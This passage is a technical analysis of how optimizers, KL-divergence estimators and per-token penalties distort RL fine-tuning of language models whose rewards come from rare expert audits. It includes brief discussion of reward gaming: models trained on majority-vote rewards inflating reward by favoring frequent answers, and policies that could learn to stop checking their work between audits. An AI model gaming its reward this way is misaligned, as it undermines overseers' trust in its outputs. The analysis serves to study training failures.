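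Some trainers set the clipping limit from recent gradients instead. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example with a constant pull toward zero and a competing pull that appears only with probability ω. If the limit is the (1 − ω) quantile of the gradient sizes, training settles at zero, as if the rare pull did not exist. By the same reasoning, if audits occur in 1% of updates and the trainer clips at the 99th percentile, the policy would never leave the reference, and s would be zero.

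Larger batches also help. With 64 outputs per update and an expert score of 1, a batch needs about seven audits before its average reward exceeds a limit of 10. That almost never happens at a 1% audit rate, so the limit that moved the balance from 2 to 0.2 would have practically no effect.

Adam, by contrast, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, give an example in which every third gradient is a large C and the other two are −1. Whenever C is greater than 2, the large gradient outweighs the other two combined and should determine which way the parameter moves. But with the decay setting in their example, Adam scales the large gradient down by a factor of almost C, and the parameter ends up at the worst point of the allowed range. They prove a similar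 failure for gradients that arrive at random.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extends the result to all fixed decay settings and to several related optimizers, including AdamW and Muon. Its large gradient is only slightly more than 2, so the three gradients nearly cancel. The reward and the penalty also nearly cancel when a policy is close to its intended balance, so the case is less contrived than it might look.

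The closest match to the linear model is in *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025), which considers quadratic losses where each data point takes one of two values, just as an audited reward is either r/p or zero. The paper proves that Adam, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, converges to the true minimum at every batch size only if the data are symmetrically distributed. For audited rewards, this would require an audit rate of 50%. Standard stochastic gradient descent has no such restriction.

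How much this matters depends on Adam's decay setting for the squared gradients. Suppose an audit arrives exactly every 100 updates, and steps are small enough for the displacement to stay almost constant between audits. The decay setting for the average gradient is 0.9, with r = 1 and β = 0.5 as before. If the decay setting for the squared gradients is 0.999, the balance is at 1.96, close to the intended 2. If it is 0.95, the balance is at about 0.57 and the policy chooses the better action 64% of the time. This corresponds to s ≈ 0.28 and an effective coefficient of about 1.8.

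With Adam's β2 set to 0.95, the effect of a large squared gradient fades over about 20 updates. By the end of a 100-update gap, the divisor has fallen by a factor of about 13, so Adam takes much larger steps toward the reference than it did just after the audit. With 0.999, the divisor hardly changes, so Adam scales the reward and penalty gradients nearly equally. Reddi and colleagues also take their example as a reason to prefer a slow decay. Both values are common. Heilman and Mohanty list 0.999 for BERT and 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. These settings come from pretraining, so a trainer would need to check what a reinforcement learning run uses.

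The size of the effect in a large network is uncertain. Adam scales each parameter's update separately, and noise from sampled outputs keeps the squared gradients higher between audits than in this calculation. Dereich and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives with a single minimum, the part of the error that a lower learning rate can't remove shrinks at least as fast as one over the batch size.

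The same scaling can also protect a run. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) shows that a learning-rate schedule fixed in advance cannot shrink only the updates where a rare shock arrives, whereas Adam's divisor grows as soon as one does. The smaller step helps if the shock is an error. In audited training, however, the shock comes from the expert's score, and it must keep its full size, on average, to offset the penalty from all the updates without an audit.

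## How the KL divergence is estimated, and the gradient each estimate gives

The calculations so far used the KL penalty's exact gradient, but people training language models have to estimate it from sampled outputs. Several common ways of doing this give the wrong gradient even on average.

### Why trainers estimate the divergence

No computer can calculate the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every output the policy could produce. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts modern vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so the number of possible 500-token outputs has more than 2,500 digits.

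The divergence between the two models on whole outputs equals the sum of their next-token divergences, averaged over the policy's outputs. After any given prefix, a trainer can compute the next-token divergence exactly from both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. For a 500-token output, that means storing at least 65 million numbers per model. Most trainers instead store only the log-probability of each token the policy sampled, and estimate the divergence from those.

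### The three formulas

Let ρ be the policy's probability of a sampled output or token divided by the reference's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates:

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = (log ρ)²/2
- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so its average is correct but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is only close to the divergence when the two models are similar. k3 adds 1/ρ − 1 to k1. Averaged over the policy's outputs, 1/ρ equals one, because weighting π_ref/π by π leaves the reference probabilities, which add up to one. The extra term therefore leaves the average unchanged. It also keeps k3 from being negative and usually offsets some of the noise in k1.

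In the earlier example, the reference gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.368 nats.

| Formula | If the policy samples "yes" | If it samples "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

k2 is 23% too low on average but has half the noise. k3 is slightly noisier than k1, so its reputation for low variance depends on the two models being close. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. An estimate accurate to about 10% would take some 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. With a true divergence of 0.5, k1's standard deviation was 2 times the true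 value and k3's was 1.7 times, while k2 was off by 25%.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellization. They replace the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with its exact average over the vocabulary. In the yes-or-no example this gives 0.368 every time. With longer outputs, the estimate still varies with the text the policy sampled before each position. But each term is a true KL divergence, so the total can't be negative, whereas k1 sometimes is.

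Zhang and Ba use less memory by computing the exact sum only for the k most likely tokens and sampling one token from the rest. They prove that a version with a small correction term has the correct value and next-token gradient for any k. In their experiments with k = 32, leaving out the sampled token made almost no difference.

### Why a correct value can have a wrong gradient

Schulman's post treats the formulas as measurements and does not discuss differentiating them. In training, the gradient is what moves the policy. A small change in the parameters has two effects on the average of an estimate k: it changes the value of k for each output, and it changes how often the policy produces that output. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

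∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of [k ∇ log π(y)]

Putting k in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed. If k is subtracted from the reward instead, the gradient contains only the second term, because the update treats the reward as a constant that multiplies ∇ log π(y). The table shows the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of "yes", again for the policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time. The correct value is +0.198, where a positive sign means the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference.

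| Formula | KL in the loss | KL in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | +0.198 |
| k2 | +0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | +0.400 | −0.202 |

Adding k1 to the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero for any policy. k2 gives the wrong value for the KL divergence but the right gradient, because differentiating ½(log ρ)² gives log ρ ∇ log π(y). The gradient of k3 is about twice as large as it should be.

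When used as a penalty in the reward, k2 and k3 push the policy *away* from the reference. This policy has to answer "no" more often to return to the reference. k1 is negative for "no", so subtracting it raises the reward for that answer. k3 is 2.39 for "no" and only 0.14 for "yes", so subtracting it makes the policy answer "no" even less often.

For k1 and k3, the two columns add up to the correct gradient, so a trainer can use either formula in both places at once, at least when the outputs come from the current policy.

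Tang and Munos found that the gradient of k3 in the loss comes entirely from the noise-reducing term 1/ρ − 1. Multiplying that term by λ leaves the average value of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ. At λ = 0, the formula is k1 and the penalty disappears. Someone who changes λ to reduce noise could therefore change the strength of the penalty without realizing it. The original description of GRPO uses k3 in the loss, and many later implementations do the same.

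### The optimum under the reversed divergence

The average gradient of k3 in the loss belongs to the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's outputs instead of the policy's. (Tang and Munos call this the "reverse" KL, while some other papers use that name for KL(π ‖ π_ref).) Both divergences are zero only when the two models agree, so without a reward they lead to the same policy. With a reward, k3 in the loss leads to

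π_rev(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is now the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The intended optimum is exponential in r/β. This one is not, and the difference can be large:

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | β | Intended optimum | Reversed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good | 50% | +1 | 0.5 | 88% | 81% |
| Rare and good | 0.1% | +1 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
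| Rare and bad | 0.1% | −1 | 0.1 | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 11,000 |

All other outputs have a reward of zero. The reversed divergence becomes very large when the policy stops producing something that the reference produces, so it discourages the policy from eliminating rare bad outputs. It does little to stop a rare output from becoming common, as long as the policy still produces the others.

The reversed objective is also linear in the reward, so audit noise does not move its optimum. More frequent audits would bring the policy closer to that optimum, which is the wrong balance between reward and the KL penalty.

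Tang and Munos also tested k3 in the loss in their tabular experiment, which had 100 actions and used 4, 16 or 64 samples per update. Policies trained this way leveled off farther from the intended optimum than policies trained with the correct gradient, and approached π_rev instead. More samples per update therefore reduce the noise but can't remove the error caused by the wrong gradient.

In a language model, the difference may be hard to see while the policy is close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and the two gradients gave similar rewards at a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it initially differed from greatly, by minimizing the KL divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, but putting k3 in the loss reduced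 it only a little.

### The effect of early tokens on later ones

A formula with the right gradient for each next-token distribution can still miss part of the gradient for the whole output. An early token affects which later tokens the policy might write, and so how far those later choices drift from the reference. Writing ρₜ for the ratio at token t, Tang and Munos give the full gradient as the average of

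Σₜ (log ρₜ + log ρₜ₊₁ + … + log ρ_T) ∇ log π(yₜ)

Most token-level losses keep only log ρₜ inside the parentheses.

Suppose both models choose evenly between two opening words. Their continuations are identical after the first word but differ by 2 nats after the second. The opening word's log-ratio is zero, so a token-level loss gives no gradient on the choice between the two openings. The full gradient with respect to the log-odds of the second opening is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the penalty lowers that opening's probability.

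If an expert's earlier corrections caused the 2-nat difference, the full gradient discourages the policy from starting texts where those corrections apply. This effect is part of the intended objective, and the audited reward balances it on average. Without the term that produces it, training reaches a different balance.

The full gradient is noisier because each token's update depends on the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. In the imitation experiment it still reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. Leaving out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero, reduced the noise and helped further, as did subtracting the average log-ratio of the other outputs.

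### What happens in language model training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares k1 and k3 in both places, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the MATH dataset of competition problems. The experiments used β between 0.05 and 1 and sampled every output from the current policy.

| Setting | Average gradient for whole outputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
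| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, weaker results |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong, can point away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward averaged 6% higher, in relative terms, than with k3 in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science tests. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to its high bias and variance. The sign of the gradient in the yes-or-no example suggests a more specific cause, because the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model and grows as the policy moves further away.

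The comparison between the two stable settings is harder to interpret. At the same β, the two penalties can differ in strength, and higher values of β lowered scores in both settings. Some of k3's disadvantage may therefore come from a stronger pull toward the reference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Llama experiment by Tang and Munos. A β of 0.05 should keep the policy closer to the reference than 0.001 does, so the direction of the divergence should matter less. Another possible cause of k3's disadvantage is the missing later-token terms. Shah and colleagues measured the divergence and entropy of the trained Qwen policies and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

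Their best evidence that the gradient is responsible comes from testing each formula in both the reward and the loss. In a 150-step Qwen run at β = 0.1, every setting with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. One of those settings, k3 in both the reward and the loss, had the best scores on the science tests. These results don't show that a penalty was needed, and in a separate test on code reasoning with a smaller Qwen model, training without a KL term did best.

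The penalty helped more when training was asynchronous, where some machines generate outputs while others update the policy, so the outputs come from slightly older versions of it. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of asynchrony and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one. When training without a KL term became unstable, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept it stable, but the other two settings did not. On the final tests of the MATH model, k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss, although none of the four gradients is exactly right for outputs from an older policy.

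Zhang and Ba reach a different conclusion about long reasoning tasks. They argue that the full gradient penalizes each token for all the drift that follows it, and that this does not help when texts are long and rewards are reliable. On seven question-answering datasets with a search engine, their method, which uses a token-level penalty, averaged 34.8%, while a method that penalizes whole outputs averaged 10.6%. Both used a slowly moving reference, but the other method was published separately, so the two may differ in more than the penalty.

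They also found that the reversed divergence, when computed with their top-k method, scored 42.3%, against 36.4% for KL(π ‖ π_ref). Adding a term that encourages variety closed the gap. The reversed divergence can therefore be a good penalty, but a trainer who uses it should not expect β to have its usual meaning.

### Rare spikes in k3

The term 1/ρ is very large when the policy samples something to which it gives a much lower probability than the reference does. At log ρ = −10, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. Because 1/ρ averages one, it can reach 22,000 at most once in 22,000 samples on average. An audited reward with a tiny audit probability has the same kind of noise, and in both cases a short run or a clipped gradient can distort the average.

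Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, compared k1, k2 and k3 in training diffusion language models. These models generate text by repeatedly filling in masked words, so the probability of an output isn't a simple product of next-token probabilities. They used an approximate log-probability for the whole output and put the penalty in the loss. On Sudoku puzzles, k3 and its gradient showed rare, extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low. With k1, the policy improved at first and then collapsed, while the estimated divergence fell below zero. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward.

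Applying k3 to whole outputs with approximate log-probabilities is a harsher test of it than ordinary training. A whole output's log-ratio can be much larger than a single token's, and exponentiating it magnifies the errors in those log-probabilities. Trainers who apply k3 token by token should see smaller spikes, but a single unlikely token can still cause one.

### Outputs from an older policy

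GRPO often makes several updates with the same batch of outputs, so even without asynchronous training, many outputs come from an older policy, π_old. The average of 1/ρ is then no longer one. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that k3 then estimates neither divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2's gradient also becomes biased, though generally less than k1's or k3's.

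*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, describes a correction: multiply each token's k3 by π/π_old, the current policy's probability of the token divided by the older policy's. The report calls the resulting gradient unbiased, and for a single token the algebra confirms this. Differentiating the product gives

(π/π_old) × [(1 − 1/ρ) + (log ρ + 1/ρ − 1)] ∇ log π = (π/π_old) × log ρ ∇ log π

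The first part in the brackets comes from differentiating k3, and the second from differentiating the ratio π/π_old. The 1/ρ terms cancel, which removes the spikes. At log ρ = −10, uncorrected k3 multiplies ∇ log π by about −22,000, while the corrected version multiplies it by −10 times the policy ratio. According to DeepSeek-V3.2, the correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference.

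The cancellation happens only if the code differentiates the ratio π/π_old. If the code treats the ratio as a constant weight, as is common for other importance weights, the gradient is again that of the reversed divergence. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by π divided by a frozen copy of itself, and apply any weight for older outputs as a constant. The quotient always equals one, but its gradient is ∇ log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. When the outputs are fresh, these two fixes and DeepSeek's all have the same token-level gradient, log ρ ∇ log π.

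The correction is also incomplete for whole outputs, because the older policy wrote the preceding text too. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. That product is very noisy, so trainers usually accept some bias instead. After 500 tokens, it is about 145 if every ratio is 1.01 and below 0.007 if every ratio is 0.99.

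A biased gradient doesn't always move the optimum. Tang and Munos note that a penalty on the squared log-ratio of the whole output doesn't change the optimal policy, even when the outputs were sampled from another policy. At the intended optimum, r(y) − β log ρ(y) is the same for every output. If a trainer applies the same weights to the reward and the penalty and subtracts their combined average, each output contributes zero to the gradient there. GRPO, by contrast, weights its reward term by π/π_old but not its KL term.

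DeepSeek-V3.2 also discards outputs with negative advantages when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. With audited rewards, this rule would drop some of the expert's low scores without scaling up the others, so the average would no longer equal the expert's score.

### Updates without an audit

When unaudited outputs earn zero and a batch contains no audit, sampling noise in the KL gradient is the only noise in the update. This noise is small compared with the noise from audits. In the linear model with 64 outputs per update, an audit rate of 1% and β = 0.5, it adds about 3% to the variance of the displacement. It would add more if outputs were long.

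A wrong average gradient is a bigger problem, because no reward opposes it until the next audit. With k1 in the loss, nothing pulls the policy back toward the reference, so corrections and harmful changes both persist. The gradient is noisy even when the policy equals the reference, where the correct gradient has no noise. With one output per update and a learning rate of 0.04, this noise would make the log-odds wander by about 0.4 over 100 unaudited updates.

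With k3 in the loss, the average pull on a displacement x in the two-action example is

sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2

instead of x. If one audit moves the log-odds by 4, half of that correction disappears after 11 updates, compared with 34 for the correct gradient. With evenly spaced audits every 100 updates, the average displacement is about 1, half the intended value, so the effective coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1. Larger batches recover only part of the loss. With 64 outputs per update, the displacement stays close to 1.44, the balance point of the reversed divergence.

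Fluctuations lower the average under the reversed pull, but not under the correct gradient. The correct pull is proportional to the displacement, so the extra pull at a high point and the reduced pull at an equally distant low point cancel. The reversed pull grows faster than the displacement, so the extra pull at high points is larger than the reduction at low points.

Using k3 in the loss removes an expert's negative corrections of rare outputs much too quickly and leaves the positive ones in place for too long. For an output that is rare under both models, the reversed pull is about 1 − e⁻ˣ. If audits have made a rare hack 20 times rarer, x is about −3, and the pull back toward the reference is about 19 when it should be 3. If audits have made a rare good output 20 times more common, the pull is only about 1, when it should also be 3.

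The KL value that trainers usually log would not reveal this error. With fresh outputs, k1 and k3 both estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref) correctly on average, whichever divergence the gradient reduces, and a controller that adjusts β uses the same value. To find the error, a trainer has to check how the code differentiates the penalty, or compare its gradient with the exact gradient on a small example.

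## How per-token penalties compete with one reward per output

Even when an estimate has the right gradient, the policy can receive an uneven signal. Each token of a long output adds its own KL term, but the expert's score arrives once, after the last token, and only if the expert reads that output. The penalty and the score still balance on average, but a training algorithm can upset that balance by how it divides them among tokens and rescales them afterwards.

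### The return of each token

With KL in the reward, the trainer treats every token as an action with a reward of its own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the usual arrangement: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the score at the end of the output and spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. A token's return is the sum of all rewards from that token onward. If R is the audited reward estimate and ρₜ is the probability ratio at token t, the return is

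Gₜ = R − β (log ρₜ + log ρₜ₊₁ + … + log ρ_T)

The return for token t is the output's reward minus the KL penalties from token t onward. It leaves out penalties from earlier tokens because token t cannot change them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this return as the advantage in *REINFORCE++*, before normalizing it. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that splitting the penalty across tokens leaves the objective unchanged, as long as the trainer does not discount later rewards.

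Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens and drifts by 0.01 nats at each. With β = 0.05, the whole penalty is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. The true score is 1, and the expert audits one output in a hundred, so the score arrives as 100 or not at all:

| Position | Drift still to come | Return without an audit | Return with an audit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 10 nats | −0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
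| Token 501 | 5 nats | −0.25 | 99.75 | 0.75 |
| Token 901 | 1 nat | −0.05 | 99.95 | 0.95 |
| Token 1,000 | 0.01 nats | −0.0005 | 99.9995 | 0.9995 |

Over a hundred such outputs, the penalty subtracts a total of 50 in small amounts, and one audit adds 100. But the training signal comes from differences between outputs. If all of them drifted by 10 nats, subtracting the average return would cancel the penalty. If drift varies around an average of 10 nats, an output that drifts by 15 nats loses 0.25 relative to the average penalty, and one that drifts by 5 nats gains 0.25.

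### What changes with length

If the policy drifts from the reference by the same amount on each token, the total penalty grows in proportion to output length. At 0.0005 per token, the penalty is 0.05 for 100 tokens, 1 for 2,000 tokens and 5 for 10,000 tokens. A policy whose outputs score at most 1 would do better to stay at the reference than to incur a penalty of 5.

The optimal policy's total KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over the reference policy, because the reference policy has no penalty and the optimal policy must do at least as well overall. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 1/0.05 = 20 nats, whatever the output's length. That allows an average of 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.002 over 10,000. Whether this limit matters depends on the correction. Fixing one wrong dosage in a medical summary takes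 a few nats, however long the summary is. Changing the tone of every sentence takes more nats in a longer text, so the same β allows less of that change in long outputs.

The penalty also favors shorter outputs. Under the return above, stopping 500 tokens early reduces the penalty by 0.25. The audited reward outweighs this on average if the missing text would have raised the expert's score by more than 0.25. In a batch without an audit, no reward offsets the reduction, so the updates favor outputs that end before they drift far from the reference model.

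*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the total KL penalty also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, because a rare word made of several tokens adds several KL terms. The effect is probably small because, as the guide notes, the later pieces of a word are largely determined by the first. The two models should therefore usually assign them similar probabilities, which makes their log-ratios close to zero.

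Some systems divide the KL penalty by the number of tokens. The penalty then no longer grows with length, but this changes the objective. In the example, the penalty becomes 0.0005 for an output of any length, which at 1,000 tokens is a thousandth of its former size. The policy could then halve the penalty on a 1,000-token output by adding another 1,000 tokens on which it agrees with the reference model.

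### Value estimates that mostly predict the penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each position in an output. The policy update then depends on how each token changed that prediction. If the value model has learned to predict the KL penalty but not the score, it gives the policy little information beyond the penalty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that this happens when the trainer discounts later rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward by γ for each token between the current token and the reward. The score lies at the far end of the output, so it shrinks the most, while the penalties on the next few tokens hardly shrink. For the first token of the 1,000-token example, the two parts of the predicted return are:

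| Discount factor | Contribution of a true score of 1 | Contribution of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | −0.05 |

At γ = 0.99, the penalty is more than a thousand times as large as the score, so the value of the opening words depends almost entirely on future drift. At γ = 1, the score is twice as large as the penalty.

To avoid relying on such values, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model that rewards individual tokens. They used rankings of whole outputs to train it to give a preferred output a higher total or average token reward than a less preferred one. The policy then trains on the token rewards directly, with a bonus for variety in place of a KL penalty.

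One test asked a small policy to write a short prompt that makes a frozen language model classify film reviews as positive or negative. The comparison method, RLPrompt, learned from one score per prompt plus a KL penalty. The advantage of token rewards grew with the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length | RLPrompt | Token-level rewards | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 90.5% | 92.6% | 2.1 |
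| 10 tokens | 75.8% | 86.0% | 10.2 |
| 20 tokens | 65.2% | 80.9% | 15.7 |

The widening gap is weak evidence for the argument. Yang and colleagues used default settings for both methods and say that RLPrompt may need careful tuning for longer prompts. RLPrompt's penalty also pulls toward a uniform distribution over tokens, not toward a reference language model. Discounting is unlikely to explain the gap unless the discount was severe, because at γ = 0.99 the first of 20 tokens would still receive 83% of the score. Yang and colleagues did not test removing only the penalty while keeping the single score.

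Their ablation supports a narrower conclusion, that feedback on individual tokens helped. When they replaced the token rewards with one learned reward per output, the average of three summarization scores fell from 32.6 to 31.7 on one news dataset and from 23.7 to 22.6 on another, and most of the advantage over earlier methods disappeared. The KL penalty may have had nothing to do with that benefit, or with the gain in a follow-up they summarize, in which finer-grained rewards raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.6 to 49.3.

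Later work mostly avoids the discount. Brown and colleagues always set γ to 1 for language models, and Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, but found that the score can still fail to reach early tokens. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which has a second decay factor, λ, often set to 0.95. The final score's direct contribution to a token is multiplied by λ for every token in between, so when λ is 0.95, about 0.6% of it remains a hundred tokens before the end.

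A discount (γ < 1) changes what the value model should predict. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, it should still predict the full return, but information about the reward moves back to earlier tokens through the model's own predictions for later ones. It moves a short distance with each round of updates, and in principle it eventually reaches the first tokens.

In practice, the reward signal may arrive too late. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 on problems from a mathematics competition. It scored 49.0 when they set λ = 1 for the value model and first trained that model on outputs of a fixed policy. Their ablations show that both changes mattered. Ordinary PPO collapsed early because they had initialized the value model from a reward model that gave low scores to unfinished text. This made early tokens look better than they were and taught the policy to write short answers.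 The KL penalty did not cause the collapse, since it is close to zero when training starts.

Rare audits should make the value model's task even harder. Suppose a value model has to learn the average return at one position, with λ = 1 and an audit rate of 1%. The audited reward has a standard deviation of about 10, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 9,900 outputs, 99 of them audited. If the KL part of the return has a standard deviation of 0.25, the same precision takes about six outputs. For most of a short run, the model would estimate the penalty accurately but the score only roughly. This calculation covers a single position, and a real network would also learn from similar prompts.

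These errors are harmless on average at λ = 1, where the predicted value serves only as a baseline and adds no bias to the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that an arbitrary value function adds no bias, but at the λ = 0.95 they suggest for the policy, the advantage replaces most of the distant score with predictions for later positions, and errors in those predictions don't cancel. A policy trained with λ = 0.95 and a value model that has learned only the penalty would mostly learn to reduce drift. GRPO and similar methods have no value model, so they avoid this particular problem.

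### Reasoning, decisions and answers

Even when the return is accurate, the penalty falls unevenly across an output because some parts have many more tokens than others. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a reasoning model's output into attempts at a solution, which may take hundreds of tokens, and decisions about whether to stop or try again, which they treat as single actions. They prove that the immediate KL penalty grows with the number of tokens in an attempt but stays constant for a decision, whereas the reward's advantage multiplies both equally. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, a 500-token attempt incurs a penalty of 0.25 and a decision incurs 0.0005.

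The difference in token counts does not by itself establish that the penalty holds the reasoning close to the reference model and leaves the decisions nearly free to change. The reward also acts on 500 tokens in the attempt and on one in the decision, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token may be the same in both. And the return of a decision includes the penalties that follow from it. Trying again leads to another 500 tokens and, if they drift as much as the earlier ones, another 0.25 of penalty. If a second attempt has a 20% chance of turning a score of 0 into a 1, it adds only 0.2 to the expected reward, so the objective favors stopping. In updates without an audit, the penalty favors stopping every time, so between audits a policy could learn to stop checking its work.

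Their experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training but never vary the KL penalty, so they don't settle the matter. On multiplications of a three-digit by a six-digit number, which the training data did not include, the reinforcement-learned model was right 90% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained to imitate outputs containing self-correction. The reinforcement-learned model still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers on such problems, while the other model's rejection rate fell toward zero. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training teach different decisions, but it doesn't show that β contributes to the difference.

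The final answer is another short part of the output that is easy to change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained without correct answers and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own outputs. Such a model can raise its reward by making frequent answers more probable, without improving its reasoning. A per-token penalty does little to prevent this because the answer has so few tokens. For example, at β = 0.05, raising the probability of one answer from 10% to 90% adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats to its log-ratio, a penalty of 0.11, while rewriting 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.01 nats each adds a penalty of 0.5.

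When models were trained on majority-vote rewards, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the models converged on the same answer for whole batches of different problems. One remedy removes the reward's gradient from the answer tokens, leaving only the KL penalty there. On nine benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9% for training on the true answers. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one, so removing the gradient accounts for only part of the gain over majority voting.

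A high reward is harder to get from an expert than from a majority vote, because repeating one popular answer gets no reward on problems where it is wrong. But if the expert grades only the final answer, the KL penalty still favors guessing a likely answer over learning to derive it. An expert who also reads the reasoning can score a guess and a derivation differently.

Other methods deliberately vary the KL penalty between tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies it selectively to tokens about which the policy is already confident, to keep training from changing their probabilities too much. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps it on tokens that are essential to the reasoning. Once the output exceeds its length budget, the loss drops the KL penalty on redundant tokens and penalizes their log-probability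 directly instead. In both methods β differs between tokens, so the closed-form optimum for a single β no longer applies. Neither method uses expert corrections to select tokens.

### What normalization does when KL is in the reward

Subtracting a baseline treats the score and the penalty alike, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation does not, because the divisor depends on whether the batch contains an audit. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that penalties in the reward add up to the intended KL term as long as the advantage is linear in the reward.

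As an illustration, suppose the KL part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.25 across outputs, which is realistic for the running example. When two models are close, the squared log-ratio of a token averages about twice its KL divergence, so 1,000 independent tokens at 0.01 nats each give a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, or 0.22 after multiplying by β.

In a batch with no audit, or whose only audit gives a score of zero, only the KL part of the reward varies. If its standard deviation is 0.25, dividing by it magnifies the penalty fourfold. In a batch of 64 outputs with one audited reward of 100, the standard deviation is 12.4, and dividing by it shrinks the penalty about twelvefold. The effective KL coefficient therefore differs by a factor of about fifty between the two batches.

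Lowering β does not help in the batches without an audit. Every reward there is proportional to β, and so is the standard deviation, so β cancels in the division. At β = 0.005 the penalty would be a tenth as large and the normalization would magnify it 40 times instead of four. For the same reason, the updates do not get smaller as the policy approaches the reference. Near the reference the log-ratios are mostly sampling noise, and normalization scales this noise up to full size. (Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) it is 10⁻⁸ under a square root, far too small to matter here.)

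That system follows the same steps. It subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.01, then sums the rewards from each action onward, then normalizes over the batch. The danger is much smaller because an evaluating model scores every action between 0 and 1, so batches in which only the penalty varies should be rare.

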